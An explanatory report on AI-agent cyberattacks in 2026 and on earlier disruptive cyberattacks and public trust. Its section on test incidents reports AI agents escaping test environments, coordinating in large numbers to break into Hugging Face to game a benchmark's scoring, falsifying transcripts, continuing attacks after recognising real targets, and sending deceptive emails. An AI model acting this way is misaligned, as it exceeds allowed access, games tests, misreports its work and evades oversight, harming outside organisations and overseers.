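Reports describe earlier attacks similar to the one Google called the "first". In August, Netzwoche's *Hacker greifen Regierung mit Team von KI-Agenten an* (2026) reported a claim by the security company Dream that attackers had used up to eight AI agents at once against what appeared to be Taiwanese government systems. The agents reportedly changed tactics when one approach failed. In July, an OpenAI agent had broken into the software platform Hugging Face, apparently without anyone choosing it as a target, so Google's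 "first" applies only to intentional attacks.

The phrase "from start to finish" also needs qualifying. Vanderlee lists the automated steps as finding the flaw, writing the exploit and using it to gain access. At the invented hospital, these steps would give the gang control of one machine, but most of the attack would remain. The attackers also had programs for exploring a network and guessing passwords, but Otto doesn't report that AI ran a whole theft or extortion. The Jerusalem Post's *Google reports first-ever autonomous AI cyberattack without human oversight* quotes Google as saying that several other attackers had automated only separate phases and tasks.

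Someone also had to install the system, pay for the models and presumably choose French websites. The Hill reported that Google's analysts placed the current threat at the fifth stage of their scale, where AI carries out several phases of an attack with at least one human operator involved. This is compatible with full automation if the operator only starts the system, but it seems a weaker claim than "no human at any stage".

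A program found on a server is better evidence of what the attackers built than of how each attack went. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, told Information Age that Google had found a system "set up to go" from a published fix to an attempted break-in without a person steering each step. Investigators would need complete logs of an attack to show that nobody stepped in during it.

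In September, according to Riley, Google had not yet seen fully autonomous attacks on real targets. CyberInsider reports a narrower claim, that Google had not seen AI find and exploit zero-days without human help. The November system did not do this either, because it attacked flaws that already had fixes, so the first such attack may be still to come. It would be more dangerous, since even prompt patching could not stop it.

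Google has a commercial interest in these findings. On the day of the November report, it published *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), which presents them alongside its AI security product. In Google's statement, Hultquist said that organisations would have to adopt AI agents for defence or risk falling behind. Dream also sells security. Such companies gain more from reporting that AI has changed the nature of attacks than from reporting that customers left old flaws unfixed.

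This is a reason to look for confirmation, but not to dismiss the cases. Google published details that weaken its sales message, including Hultquist's remark that the attacks needed no groundbreaking methods. The best confirmation would come from organisations that do not sell security products, and in late November several government agencies issued their own warnings.

### Switzerland's changing count

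On 24 November, Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed the country's first attacks with AI agents in *Cyberattacks involving AI agents* and stated that every such attack that it knew of had succeeded. The next day, Inside IT reported a 100% success rate in the headline of *Cyberangriffe mit KI* (2026). The agency has since given two other counts.

| Date in 2026 | Attacks | Successful | Targets |
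|---|---|---|---|
| 24 November | Not stated | All | Organisations in at least two sectors |
| 26 November | 5 | 4 | Three operators of critical infrastructure, two of them successfully; also smaller companies |
| 2 December | 10 | 3 | Six cantonal authorities, two financial companies, an IT provider and an educational institution |

Florian Schütz, the agency's director, gave the second count in an interview with the public broadcaster SRF. Constantin (2026) notes in *Switzerland confirms first AI agent cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* that SRF did not explain why this count differed from the advisory. Netzwoche reports that the third count also came through SRF.

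The success rate was likely to fall as reports came in, because an organisation that loses data has a strong reason to investigate, while one whose defences held may never notice the attack. After the agency publicised the attacks, more organisations probably checked their logs and found failed attempts. The true success rate could therefore be well below the latest figure of 30%.

Late reports of failed attacks can't explain why the number of successes fell from four to three. The agency may have reclassified a case, or the December count may cover only institutions and leave out some of the smaller companies. A success rate based on so few cases would be very uncertain even if they were a random sample.

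Schütz said the attacks had caused no major outages. The December list includes no hospital, power company or water supplier. The November count sounds more alarming because Switzerland defines critical infrastructure broadly. One of the attacks on cantonal authorities succeeded, and both attacks on financial companies failed. The known harm is data theft, as at the University of Lugano, where Valnegri worries that criminals could use the stolen data to apply to banks, insurers or public offices in other people's names.

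It is also unclear how many more attacks to expect. The Swiss agency found that the number of AI attack agents reachable over the internet had almost doubled since October. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) points out that this figure counts tools, not attacks or victims. Security teams use the same tools to test their own networks. Raphael Reischuk, who co-founded Switzerland's test institute for cybersecurity, expects a larger wave of attacks. Schütz told SRF that he did not expect an "apocalypse", although attacks were becoming faster and more intense.

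### Warnings from Italy, Britain and India

Italy's national incident-response team issued a bulletin in the same week as the Swiss advisory. The Hacker News reports that the team had itself observed campaigns in which AI agents broke into many systems within a few hours. The agents worked in parallel and combined software flaws with stolen passwords and configuration mistakes.

Britain's NCSC reported "a marked rise in AI-assisted cyber attacks" since September. Some gave attackers a foothold for further attacks, and others interrupted victims' online services. The interruptions are important because the cases that Anthropic and Google described mostly ended in theft or unauthorised access. But they could range from a public website being offline for an hour to a patient-booking system failing for a week. Unless we know how long each interruption lasted and how many people it affected, these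 incidents are evidence only of interrupted service, not of lasting harm.

India's computer emergency response team, CERT-In, reported the most direct financial harm. The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) describes intruders who altered business records or approvals so that the victims' own systems paid out money. The victims included banks, other financial firms and companies that handle government-linked payments. The payments followed normal procedures, so they set off no alarms.

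CERT-In gave no total for the losses. India's cybercrime centre described unauthorised transactions of several crore rupees (one crore is 10 million rupees, or roughly $100,000). A large bank can absorb losses of that size, though a small payment company might struggle to. The harm could be much greater if a bank could no longer tell which of its records were correct, but CERT-In reported no such case.

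The latest Indian advisory did not attribute the payments to anyone. Earlier in November, CERT-In had blamed a group it calls Crafty Falcon for a wave of AI-driven attacks on financial firms, but it is not clear whether that group was also responsible for the payments. CERT-In also found that agents had cut the time between entry and final harm from days to a few hours in one campaign. This reduction is a more useful measure of AI's effect than the number of attacks, because it compares the same kind of crime with and without agents. CERT-In did not publish the number of cases behind the finding, which would have made it more useful.

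These warnings are not completely independent of the companies' reports, because governments share information with security firms and publicity about AI attacks encourages victims to look for AI in their own logs. But Switzerland's cases came from victims, Italy's team saw some of the attacks itself, and Britain dates the increase to two months before Google announced its "first". The rise in AI-assisted attacks is therefore unlikely to be only a product of marketing.

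### Fast attacks on old weaknesses

The agencies broadly agree with Google that attackers use AI to attack many organisations in a short time, and that they mostly get in through known flaws, default passwords and badly configured systems. Schütz likewise told SRF that AI agents cannot get into a system without a flaw. Britain's NCSC says the attacks differ from earlier ones in their speed, persistence and low cost.

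This makes the cases less alarming for a well-run organisation but more alarming for one that has neglected its security. Agents could try all several hundred organisations on the gang's list in an afternoon, including a hospital that a human gang might never have had time to try.

Google's and the agencies' accounts of how easy such attacks are to detect can both be true, though they appear to conflict. Google found that the automated tools left conspicuous traces. Italy's bulletin warns that each action looks like normal traffic when examined alone, and that defenders have to consider its timing, its origin and the amount of data involved. For example, opening one patient's file is normal for a nurse, but an account that opens 8,000 at once is easy to recognise as suspicious.

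By then, however, most of the files may already be gone. Intruders in Mandiant's 2025 investigations went undetected for a median of 14 days, whereas the criminals in India needed only a few hours to reach the money. Conspicuous traces help the hospital only if a person or an authorized program responds during the attack. Because the hospital's small IT team does not work at night, it would have to decide in advance which accounts and connections a program may cut off automatically, and a mistake could lock a doctor out during an emergency.

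Slower procedures can also limit the damage. CERT-In found that the Indian victims had weaknesses in how they checked changes to business records. If a second person has to confirm a new bank account by phone, an agent that alters the account in seconds gains little from its speed.

### Patching deadlines

The Swiss NCSC advises organisations to install critical updates on internet-facing systems within 24 hours of release. CISA gives US federal agencies three days for the most urgent flaws. In Verizon's data, the median organisation took 43 days to fix a flaw fully.

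The real gap is probably smaller, because Verizon's figure covers all kinds of systems and measures the time to a full fix. An organisation that patched its internet-facing server on the first day and an office computer on the forty-third might count as taking 43 days. However, the median leaves out most flaws, because organisations never finished fixing them.

A 24-hour deadline is more realistic if it applies to only a few machines. The hypothetical hospital might have a remote-access product, a webmail server and a patient-booking site on the internet. Its IT team could update those three overnight more easily than every scanner and records terminal in the building, provided somebody is on duty when the update appears and can undo it if it fails.

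Even organisations that meet the deadline could be too late. Suppose an automated system has an exploit ready 12 hours after a patch appears, then takes six hours to work through its targets. An organisation that patches after 24 hours will do so six hours after the campaign has ended. But most hastily written exploits don't work. Otto reports that two patches for PHP, a programming language behind many websites, were released on 21 October, and that hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most did nothing and were probably AI-generated. Attackers need only one that works, but finding it may take time.

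Patches also do not fix several of the weaknesses the agencies describe, such as an easily guessed password, a login page without a second step, or a password that a programmer left in published code. The Swiss advice therefore includes requiring a second login step for everything staff can reach over the internet, and taking systems off the internet where possible. The hospital could restrict its remote-access product to a short list of approved addresses, which would keep out most automated attackers even in the hours before it installs a patch.

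## Intrusions caused by AI models during testing

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody had told the models to attack it. OpenAI was running them, without safeguards that its public products have, on tasks from ExploitGym, the benchmark in which an agent turns a known flaw into a working exploit. Smaller incidents soon came to light in tests of models from Anthropic and Google.

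These cases show what agents can do to a real company when nobody is directing them, and they are much better documented than any attack by criminals or states. Because no malicious user was involved, they do not indicate how often criminals use AI.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model the company never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. The agents were supposed to work separately and offline, but they reached the internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws in a software service inside OpenAI's network.

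The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to agents probing its network, but the staff on call let the test continue |
| 4–7 July | The agents' activity crashes the internal service; OpenAI repairs it and resumes testing |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access |
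| 10 July | An agent finds 14 Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing which model was behind it |
| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring raises an alert about suspicious activity on its own network |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the activity to Hugging Face and informs the company |
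| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

The agents ran code on 41 of the servers that process datasets for Hugging Face and gained full control of at least one machine. They also obtained four private code repositories, a limited amount of internal data and credentials for the company's internal systems. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered the public models or datasets. Altering them could have spread the attack to the many organisations that download them.

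Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, using a system in which a language model sorts security alerts. The company later reconstructed roughly 17,600 actions by the agents. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the daily totals, which peaked at 7,677 on 11 July, or about one action every 11 seconds. The total includes 3,779 actions on 9 July, when the agents were still getting out of OpenAI's test environment, so around 13,800 came later.

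Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack commands. The company then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines and did in hours what it says would usually take days. The invented hospital's small IT team is unlikely to have such a model ready.

On 16 July, Hugging Face could tell that AI agents had carried out the attack, but not who was running them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI found out. Nine days after the first break-in, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials its own investigation had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. It took this long even though OpenAI had detailed logs of its agents' actions. A criminal running an open-weight model would have had no reason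 to contact Hugging Face.

OpenAI could have stopped the attack before it began. It already had software that scans models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it was not using the software on these tests. The company estimates that the software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

### What the agents were after

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' messages and reasoning. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate through the internal service and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

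Many of these agents were stuck on tasks that may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. The agents rarely gave up, and some tried increasingly risky methods as they worked.

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how ExploitGym's scoring worked so that they could fool it. Stealing the answers is a less likely motive, because within hours of making contact the agents had worked out how to generate the hidden strings that ExploitGym asks for. Their written reasoning assumed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained each string. OpenAI's version of the program made no such check, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

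A few agents described the attack as unethical in their reasoning and left, but over 90% of the 533 agents exchanging messages during the attack quickly took part.

OpenAI later repeated the benchmark with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software, and found that models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. This is more reassuring about accidents with public products than about misuse, because a criminal would order the attack deliberately and could choose a model without those protections.

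### Breaches in other companies' tests

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them Claude broke into real systems belonging to three organisations. Claude was told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which provided the test environment, had left a connection open.

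In the most serious case, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 got into that company's database, which held several hundred rows of live data, and continued even after noting in its reasoning that the system was real. In another test, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to go further into its network. An unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

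The rate of six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, probably understates how readily the models would attack a real system they could reach, because Anthropic's total includes every run in which Claude could have obtained internet access, even if it never did.

Google disclosed a similar case on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal had reported it. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Gemini entered three companies' systems in May during a test that Irregular ran. It guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from public code repositories in the other two. Here too, the fictional company had the same name as a real one. According to *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (Xinhua, 2026), Google maintains that the breaches did no damage and did not involve misalignment, meaning a model acting against its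 developer's intentions. Google said that Gemini stopped when it determined that the companies were real.

OpenAI (2026) reported in August that during testing with Irregular, one of its models had also broken into a real website with the same name as a fictional target.

AISI deliberately gave the models it tested internet access. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports 19 unsanctioned actions in AISI's July tests, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The models created fake identities, sent deceptive emails to real people and tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. AISI regards the 19 actions as a few connected behaviours. It was also unsure when the models had recognised that they were dealing with the real world.

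The break-ins during Irregular's tests mostly relied on basic faults such as weak passwords and exposed credentials. By 30 July, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations its models had broken into, and neither had detected anything, although the earliest breaches dated from April. Hugging Face caught a far more sophisticated attack within days because it was watching for one. A regional hospital is probably more like the organisations that noticed nothing than like Hugging Face.

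### A nearly complete record of an unattended attack

The Hugging Face intrusion is better documented than GTG-1002's espionage campaign, of which Anthropic could see only part. OpenAI has the agents' commands and written reasoning, and Hugging Face has its own logs. No unseen operator chose targets or checked results. The records also include the agents' mistakes, disagreements and refusals, which rarely appear in reports on criminals.

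According to the records, agents found and exploited previously unknown flaws in the systems of Hugging Face, a company that monitors its network, whereas criminals' agents have mostly relied on known flaws. The incident also demonstrates more than most cyber-range results, because the target was a working business with its own security staff. Those staff may have been slow to hear of the attack, much of which took place over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach someone within minutes on any day.

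The evidence has some gaps. Wijk and colleagues checked transcripts and found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of them by making one command look like another. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and did not investigate the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own network. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

The case is weak evidence of what agents would do for a criminal. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Agents working for a ransomware gang would have to find the most damaging files and destroy the backups, which the agents in this case had no reason to attempt. The agents in this case also had resources that few gangs could match. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and the ones that carried out the attack used an exceptionally large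 amount of computing power.

The intrusion also does not show how well agents can hide. Hugging Face had to separate real damage from decoy activity, so the agents' actions were not easy to trace. But in every case Wijk and colleagues saw where the agents' reasoning mentioned altering their own transcripts, the aim was to fool the scoring program, not people. Agents instructed to avoid a company's security staff might have stayed in the network longer.

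Hugging Face reported stolen data and credentials, not a long outage, and it is not an essential service. In the terms used for the invented hospital, this was a successful intrusion. The clearest interruption was at OpenAI, where the agents used an internal service so heavily that it crashed on 4 July. Agents could crash a hospital's records system in the same way without anyone intending it, but a few days' trouble with a research tool doesn't show how much harm that would cause.

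### The California lawsuit

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The state alleges that OpenAI officials admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). It also accuses the company of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

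If the figure is right, the published cases are a small part of the total. But an agent can escape its developer's control without entering anyone else's system, so the figure does not mean that OpenAI's models broke into 80 organisations. In September, for example, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed an episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers had found roughly 17,000 posts on one long-dormant German wiki.

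California alleges in its lawsuit that OpenAI broke the state's unfair competition law by deceiving the public about its safeguards, and that the company is a public nuisance. Bonta says that OpenAI's practices could put critical infrastructure and institutions at risk (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). This is a claim about future harm, and none of the incidents described here shut down an essential service.

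California wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalty would be $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The state also wants the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them, which could cost far more.

OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI company has found. It pointed to its technical report, the independent investigation and its stronger safeguards. But the breaches at Anthropic and Google resulted from connections left open by mistake, whereas OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment after weeks of warning signs.

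### The European Commission's inquiries

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported that the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act, sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information in October. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of that report, *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), the office had decided that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient. It asked about security, external testing and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

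Formal investigations may follow in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report of 4 December that cited people familiar with the matter (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. It wants to know whether the breaches affected any organisations in the EU. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales.

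The Commission may not have the power to act, because the AI Act exempts research and the incidents happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess the risks of internal research, but legal experts have questioned whether the law allows this.

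## What earlier cyberattacks did to institutions

Cyberattacks have cut off electricity, shut down a national tax system and stopped car factories for weeks, all without any known help from AI. Readers can judge claims that automated attacks could destabilise an institution by looking at how well institutions survived those disruptions.

### Six attacks and a faulty update

| Case | What stopped | How long | Cost |
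|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine's power grid, December 2015 | Electricity for about 225,000 customers | One to six hours | No reliable total |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | Computers at Ukrainian ministries and banks, and at companies worldwide | Days to weeks | About $10 billion (estimates run from $3 billion to $57 billion) |
| Colonial Pipeline, May 2021 | A pipeline carrying nearly half of the US East Coast's fuel | Five days, then several more to refill filling stations | A $4.4 million ransom, about half of it later recovered, plus lost business |
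| Costa Rica's government, April 2022 | Tax and customs systems, then public health records | About two months for tax and customs | No agreed total |
| Change Healthcare, February 2024 | Insurance claims and prescriptions across the US | Weeks for most services, nine months for the last | About $3.1 billion to its owner, UnitedHealth |
| CrowdStrike update, July 2024 | About 8.5 million Windows computers | Hours to about ten days | $1 billion to $5.4 billion |
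| Jaguar Land Rover, August 2025 | Car production, and work at many suppliers | Over a month, with normal output by mid-November | About £1.9 billion to the UK economy |

In Ukraine, intruders took over the computers of three electricity distributors and switched off dozens of substations. They also damaged the equipment that let operators control substations remotely, so engineers drove out and restored the power by hand. The control centres were still not fully working more than two months later. The US government blames Russian military intelligence for the attack.

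The US and Britain blame the same Russian agency for NotPetya, which spread through an update to Ukrainian tax software. NotPetya looked like ransomware, but victims could not get their data back by paying. The Danish shipping company Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days, while its staff handled most of the usual cargo by hand. The recovery depended partly on luck, because the only surviving copy of the company's central database of user accounts was on a machine in Ghana that a power cut had disconnected before NotPetya reached it.

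Attackers encrypted Colonial Pipeline's business computers, and the company shut down its pipeline as a precaution. Colonial paid for a decryption tool, but the tool was so slow that the company also relied on its backups.

The ransomware gang Conti encrypted systems at Costa Rica's finance ministry, and the government refused to pay. Customs officers went back to paper, goods piled up at the ports, and thousands of teachers received the wrong pay or none. The new president declared a national emergency in May, and Conti urged citizens to overthrow the government. At the end of that month, a different gang attacked the public health service. Hospitals lost access to digital records, and tens of thousands of appointments were missed. The tax and customs systems came back in June, after help from the US, Spain and Microsoft.

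The attack on Change Healthcare mostly harmed other organisations. Change passes insurance claims and payments between insurers, pharmacies and doctors. A hospital could still have treated patients during the outage, but it might have gone weeks without being paid. UnitedHealth, Change's owner, lent healthcare providers about $9 billion without interest, and the US government advanced them over $3 billion more. UnitedHealth also paid the attackers $22 million but did not get the stolen data back.

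A cyberattack stopped production at Jaguar Land Rover (JLR), which normally builds around 1,000 cars a day in Britain (Hallam, 2025). Computer Weekly's *Jaguar Land Rover attack to cost UK £1.9bn, say cyber monitors* reports that the stoppage harmed more than 5,000 other organisations. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit, estimated the cost to the UK at £1.9 billion, with a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion. That estimate may be too high, because the centre thought a full recovery might take until January 2026, but JLR (2025) announced on 14 November that production was back to normal.

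Dealing with the attack cost JLR £196 million in the quarter to September and, according to JLR (2026), another £64 million in the next quarter. The UK's statistics office, ONS, found that vehicle production fell by 28.6% in September 2025, which took 0.17 percentage points off monthly GDP. GDP fell by 0.1% that month. The attack and restructuring at commercial vehicle plants both contributed to the fall in production.

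A faulty update, not an attack, caused the CrowdStrike outage. The security company sent the update to its customers' Windows computers, which crashed and could not restart normally. This was a common-mode failure, in which many organisations fail at once because they depend on the same product. CrowdStrike knew the cause almost immediately, withdrew the update after 78 minutes and published a fix, but staff had to repair many of the machines one by one. An attacker who gained control of such an update could do more harm by destroying data and hiding how it had happened.

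### Which case came closest to destabilisation

All seven cases interrupted service, the third of the four outcomes defined at the start. All but the CrowdStrike outage began with a successful intrusion. None is known to have caused the lasting loss that would count as institutional destabilisation.

Of the earlier cyberattacks, those on Costa Rica came closest to making a government fail. They hit several state functions at once, including tax collection, and the disruption lasted for months. But the government continued to function, its systems came back online, and no uprising followed the gang's call for one.

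Lasting harm from a cyberattack is hard to identify, as JLR's accounts show. JLR (2026) reported that revenue in the first three months of 2026 was 51.4% higher than in the previous quarter but still 11.1% lower than a year earlier. The company also faced US tariffs, a weak Chinese market and the planned end of older Jaguar models, so the attack can't account for the whole drop.

The strongest evidence that an attack can permanently damage an institution comes from a much smaller case, St Margaret's Health, which ran two hospitals in rural Illinois. A ransomware attack in 2021 stopped it from billing insurers for months. It closed in 2023 and named the attack as one of the causes, along with the pandemic and staff shortages. An attack that a national health system withstands easily can therefore help to close a hospital that was already short of money.

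### What limited the harm

Manual work saved the most time in Ukraine, where engineers knew how to operate the substations without computers. It was less effective in Costa Rica because paper forms could keep some goods moving but not replace a national tax system. Manual work also requires staff who remember how to do it, and enough of them to handle the extra load.

During the Colonial shutdown, ships, lorries and other pipelines carried some of the missing fuel, and the government relaxed its transport rules to let them carry more. Doctors who used Change could send claims through a competitor instead, but setting up a new connection took time, and many were already running out of money.

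State support is harder to assess. The British government guaranteed a commercial loan of up to £1.5 billion to JLR. The minister had to order the export credit agency to provide the guarantee because it fell outside the agency's usual criteria (Mahajan, 2025, *UK Government Backs £1.5bn Loan Guarantee for Jaguar Land Rover*). JLR had not drawn on the loan by the end of December. The guarantee may have reassured banks and suppliers, but the company also had £1.9 billion in cash and other credit available, so it might have survived without help. For many American clinics, by contrast, advance payments replaced income that had stopped completely.

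The attackers' aims also mattered. Criminals want a victim who can pay, and some avoid attacks that draw too much police attention. In September 2020, a gang whose ransomware had disabled the university hospital in Düsseldorf, apparently by mistake, handed over the decryption key for free after police told it that it had hit a hospital. The attackers behind NotPetya provided no working way to recover data, and it was the costliest attack in the table. In Ukraine's grid attack, the intruders cut the power for hours, and it is not clear whether they were unable to keep it off longer or chose not to.

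### Effects on public confidence

The Düsseldorf attack also led to one of the few studies of public confidence after a real incident. Political scientists Ryan Shandler and Miguel Alberto Gomez surveyed 707 residents of the surrounding state between 30 September and 6 October 2020, about a week after media coverage peaked. They asked respondents to rate, from 1 to 6, their confidence that the German government could prevent future cyberattacks, and compared people who could pick the attack out of a list of real and invented local events with people who could not.

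Among the 595 people who remained after the two groups were matched on their characteristics, those who knew about the attack were 0.2 points less confident (95% interval 0.02 to 0.37). This difference is small, and the attack may not have caused it. Nobody was assigned at random to hear about the attack, and people who follow the news may differ from others in ways the matching missed.

Shandler and Gomez attribute the lower confidence to emotion. People who knew about the attack felt more anger, which was associated with higher confidence, and more dread, which was associated with lower confidence. The researchers conclude that dread outweighed anger, but their figures don't support this. A given amount of dread had more effect than the same amount of anger, but the attack raised anger about three times as much as dread. The effects of anger (+0.067 points) and dread (−0.061 points) almost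 cancel, so nearly all of the 0.2-point difference must have another cause.

A summary of the survey for the US think tank CFR described the loss of trust as "sharp and enduring" and reported that 83% of respondents had lost at least some trust. A single survey can't establish how long the effect lasted or how much trust people had before.

*Trust at Risk* (2024), a further analysis of the same data by Gomez and Shandler, found that political trust was highest among people who lived near the hospital and lowest among those far away. They suggest that distant residents imagined the attack was worse than it was. If so, people who depend on an attacked hospital may be less likely to abandon it than national polls imply.

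Randomised experiments can separate the effect of an attack from the habits of people who follow the news, but they have to use simulated attacks. Matzkin, Shandler and Canetti (2024), in *The limits of cyberattacks in eroding political trust*, showed simulated attacks on critical infrastructure to 607 people in the US, 594 in the UK and 627 in Israel. Trust in the government's ability to protect people did not fall in any of the three countries, and it rose in the US because the attacks made people angry.

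These experiments were not large enough to rule out a small effect in any one country. The Düsseldorf difference was about 0.18 standard deviations, judging by the width of its interval. If each country's participants were split into two equal groups, each experiment had about a 40% chance of missing an effect of that size, and the chance that all three would miss it was about 6%. The results are therefore evidence against a general loss of trust.

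Cyberattacks may damage trust in elections more easily than they damage governments' reputation for security. Shandler, DeMattee and Schneier (2025), in *Cyberattacks Shake Voters’ Trust in Elections, Regardless of Party*, surveyed more than 3,000 US voters before and after the 2024 presidential election. They randomly assigned people to watch invented news reports of attacks on election systems, reports of attacks on other infrastructure such as the power grid, or neutral reports. Reports of either kind of attack lowered trust in the election. Belief in an accurate count fell nearly twice as much among people who had voted on digital machines as among those who had voted by post.

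Their account gives no overall effect size and does not establish how long the distrust lasted. It reports that two-thirds of Democratic voters became more sceptical of the result, but their candidate had just lost, and supporters of losing candidates often lose trust even without news of a cyberattack.

An average can also hide opposite reactions. Dor, Shandler and colleagues (2024), in *Fear over facts*, surveyed the same people immediately before and after a real attack on an Israeli hospital. Those who already considered cyberattacks threatening became more worried, while those who had thought them harmless became surer of that view.

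None of these studies measured what people did. The Colonial shutdown provides some evidence, because drivers rushed to fill their tanks and thousands of filling stations ran dry. Some were in Florida, which gets most of its fuel by sea, so fear of a shortage caused the shortages there, rather than the attack itself. The buying stopped once the pipeline was running again, so the loss of confidence in the fuel supply was brief. Models of financial contagion examine why a bank might not survive even a brief loss of confidence.

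### Estimates of catastrophic losses

Johansmeyer (2026), in *Rewriting History*, collected published estimates for 24 cyber events since 1998 that each cost at least $800 million in 2025 dollars and affected many victims. These total about $356 billion, slightly more than the $320 billion that natural disasters cost in 2024 alone. About 82% of the losses occurred from 1998 to 2004, mainly because of email worms such as SoBig and MyDoom. He concludes that economies can absorb such attacks and that governments should put more effort into recovery.

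The comparison with natural disasters would hold even if the estimates were wrong by a factor of two or three. The decline over time is less certain. SoBig and MyDoom make up 41% of the total, and Johansmeyer chose the figures for both largely because they agreed with those of mi2g, a consultancy that critics accused of exaggerating cyber risks. He acknowledges relying on popular articles and his own judgement.

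His choice of estimates also makes the decline look steeper. He picked estimates near the top of the published range for the four costliest early events, and near the bottom for two recent ones. He put the CrowdStrike outage at $1.7 billion and the MOVEit data thefts of 2023 at $1 billion, but the highest estimates were $5.4 billion and $15.8 billion. He had reasons for each choice. For example, the highest CrowdStrike figure conflicted with insurers' estimates. Even at the highest figures, the two events together would have cost far less than SoBig, so there would still be a decline, but a smaller one.

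Cost estimates for recent incidents have changed considerably. In an interview with the online magazine War on the Rocks, Johansmeyer put the combined cost of MOVEit, Change Healthcare, CrowdStrike and an attack on the car-dealership supplier CDK at $8–10 billion, while *Rewriting History* puts it at $5.3 billion. Its figure of $1.6 billion for Change Healthcare comes from an April 2024 forecast of UnitedHealth's losses. That forecast was about half of what the company eventually reported, and the figure excludes losses at hospitals and clinics.

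The trend in the number of events depends on the period. Fourteen of the 24 had happened by 2004, but four happened in 2023 and 2024, after only three in the previous 14 years. The Loop's *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend* presents Johansmeyer's view that catastrophes have become smaller but apparently more frequent.

His criteria leave out some of the cases most relevant to institutions, including the attacks on Ukraine's grid, Colonial and Costa Rica. They also leave out the attack on JLR, even though its estimated cost of about $2.5 billion exceeds his figure for any of the four events in 2023 and 2024. Nor can a list of costs show which institutions were in danger. SoBig supposedly cost more than five times as much as NotPetya, but much of that cost was spread over a huge number of computer users, most of whom lost some time and cleaned up their machines.

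A more basic objection is that 27 years is a short time to observe rare events. If a devastating attack had a 10% chance of happening each year, the chance of 27 years without one would still be about 6%. The record therefore makes a yearly risk much above 10% unlikely, but it is too short to distinguish a risk of 5% from one of 0.1%. It is also a poor guide to the future if attackers' abilities or society's dependence on computers are changing quickly.

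Insurers and researchers have tried to fill this gap by modelling scenarios. The insurance market Lloyd's of London modelled an attack on the global financial system that would cost $3.5 trillion over five years, nearly ten times Johansmeyer's total for all 24 events. Eling's *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks* also estimates losses from extreme events and argues that insurers and governments should prepare for them. Johansmeyer puts little trust in such predictions because they extrapolate so far from limited data. A scenario can show how large a loss might be if its assumptions hold, but it provides no independent evidence that they will.

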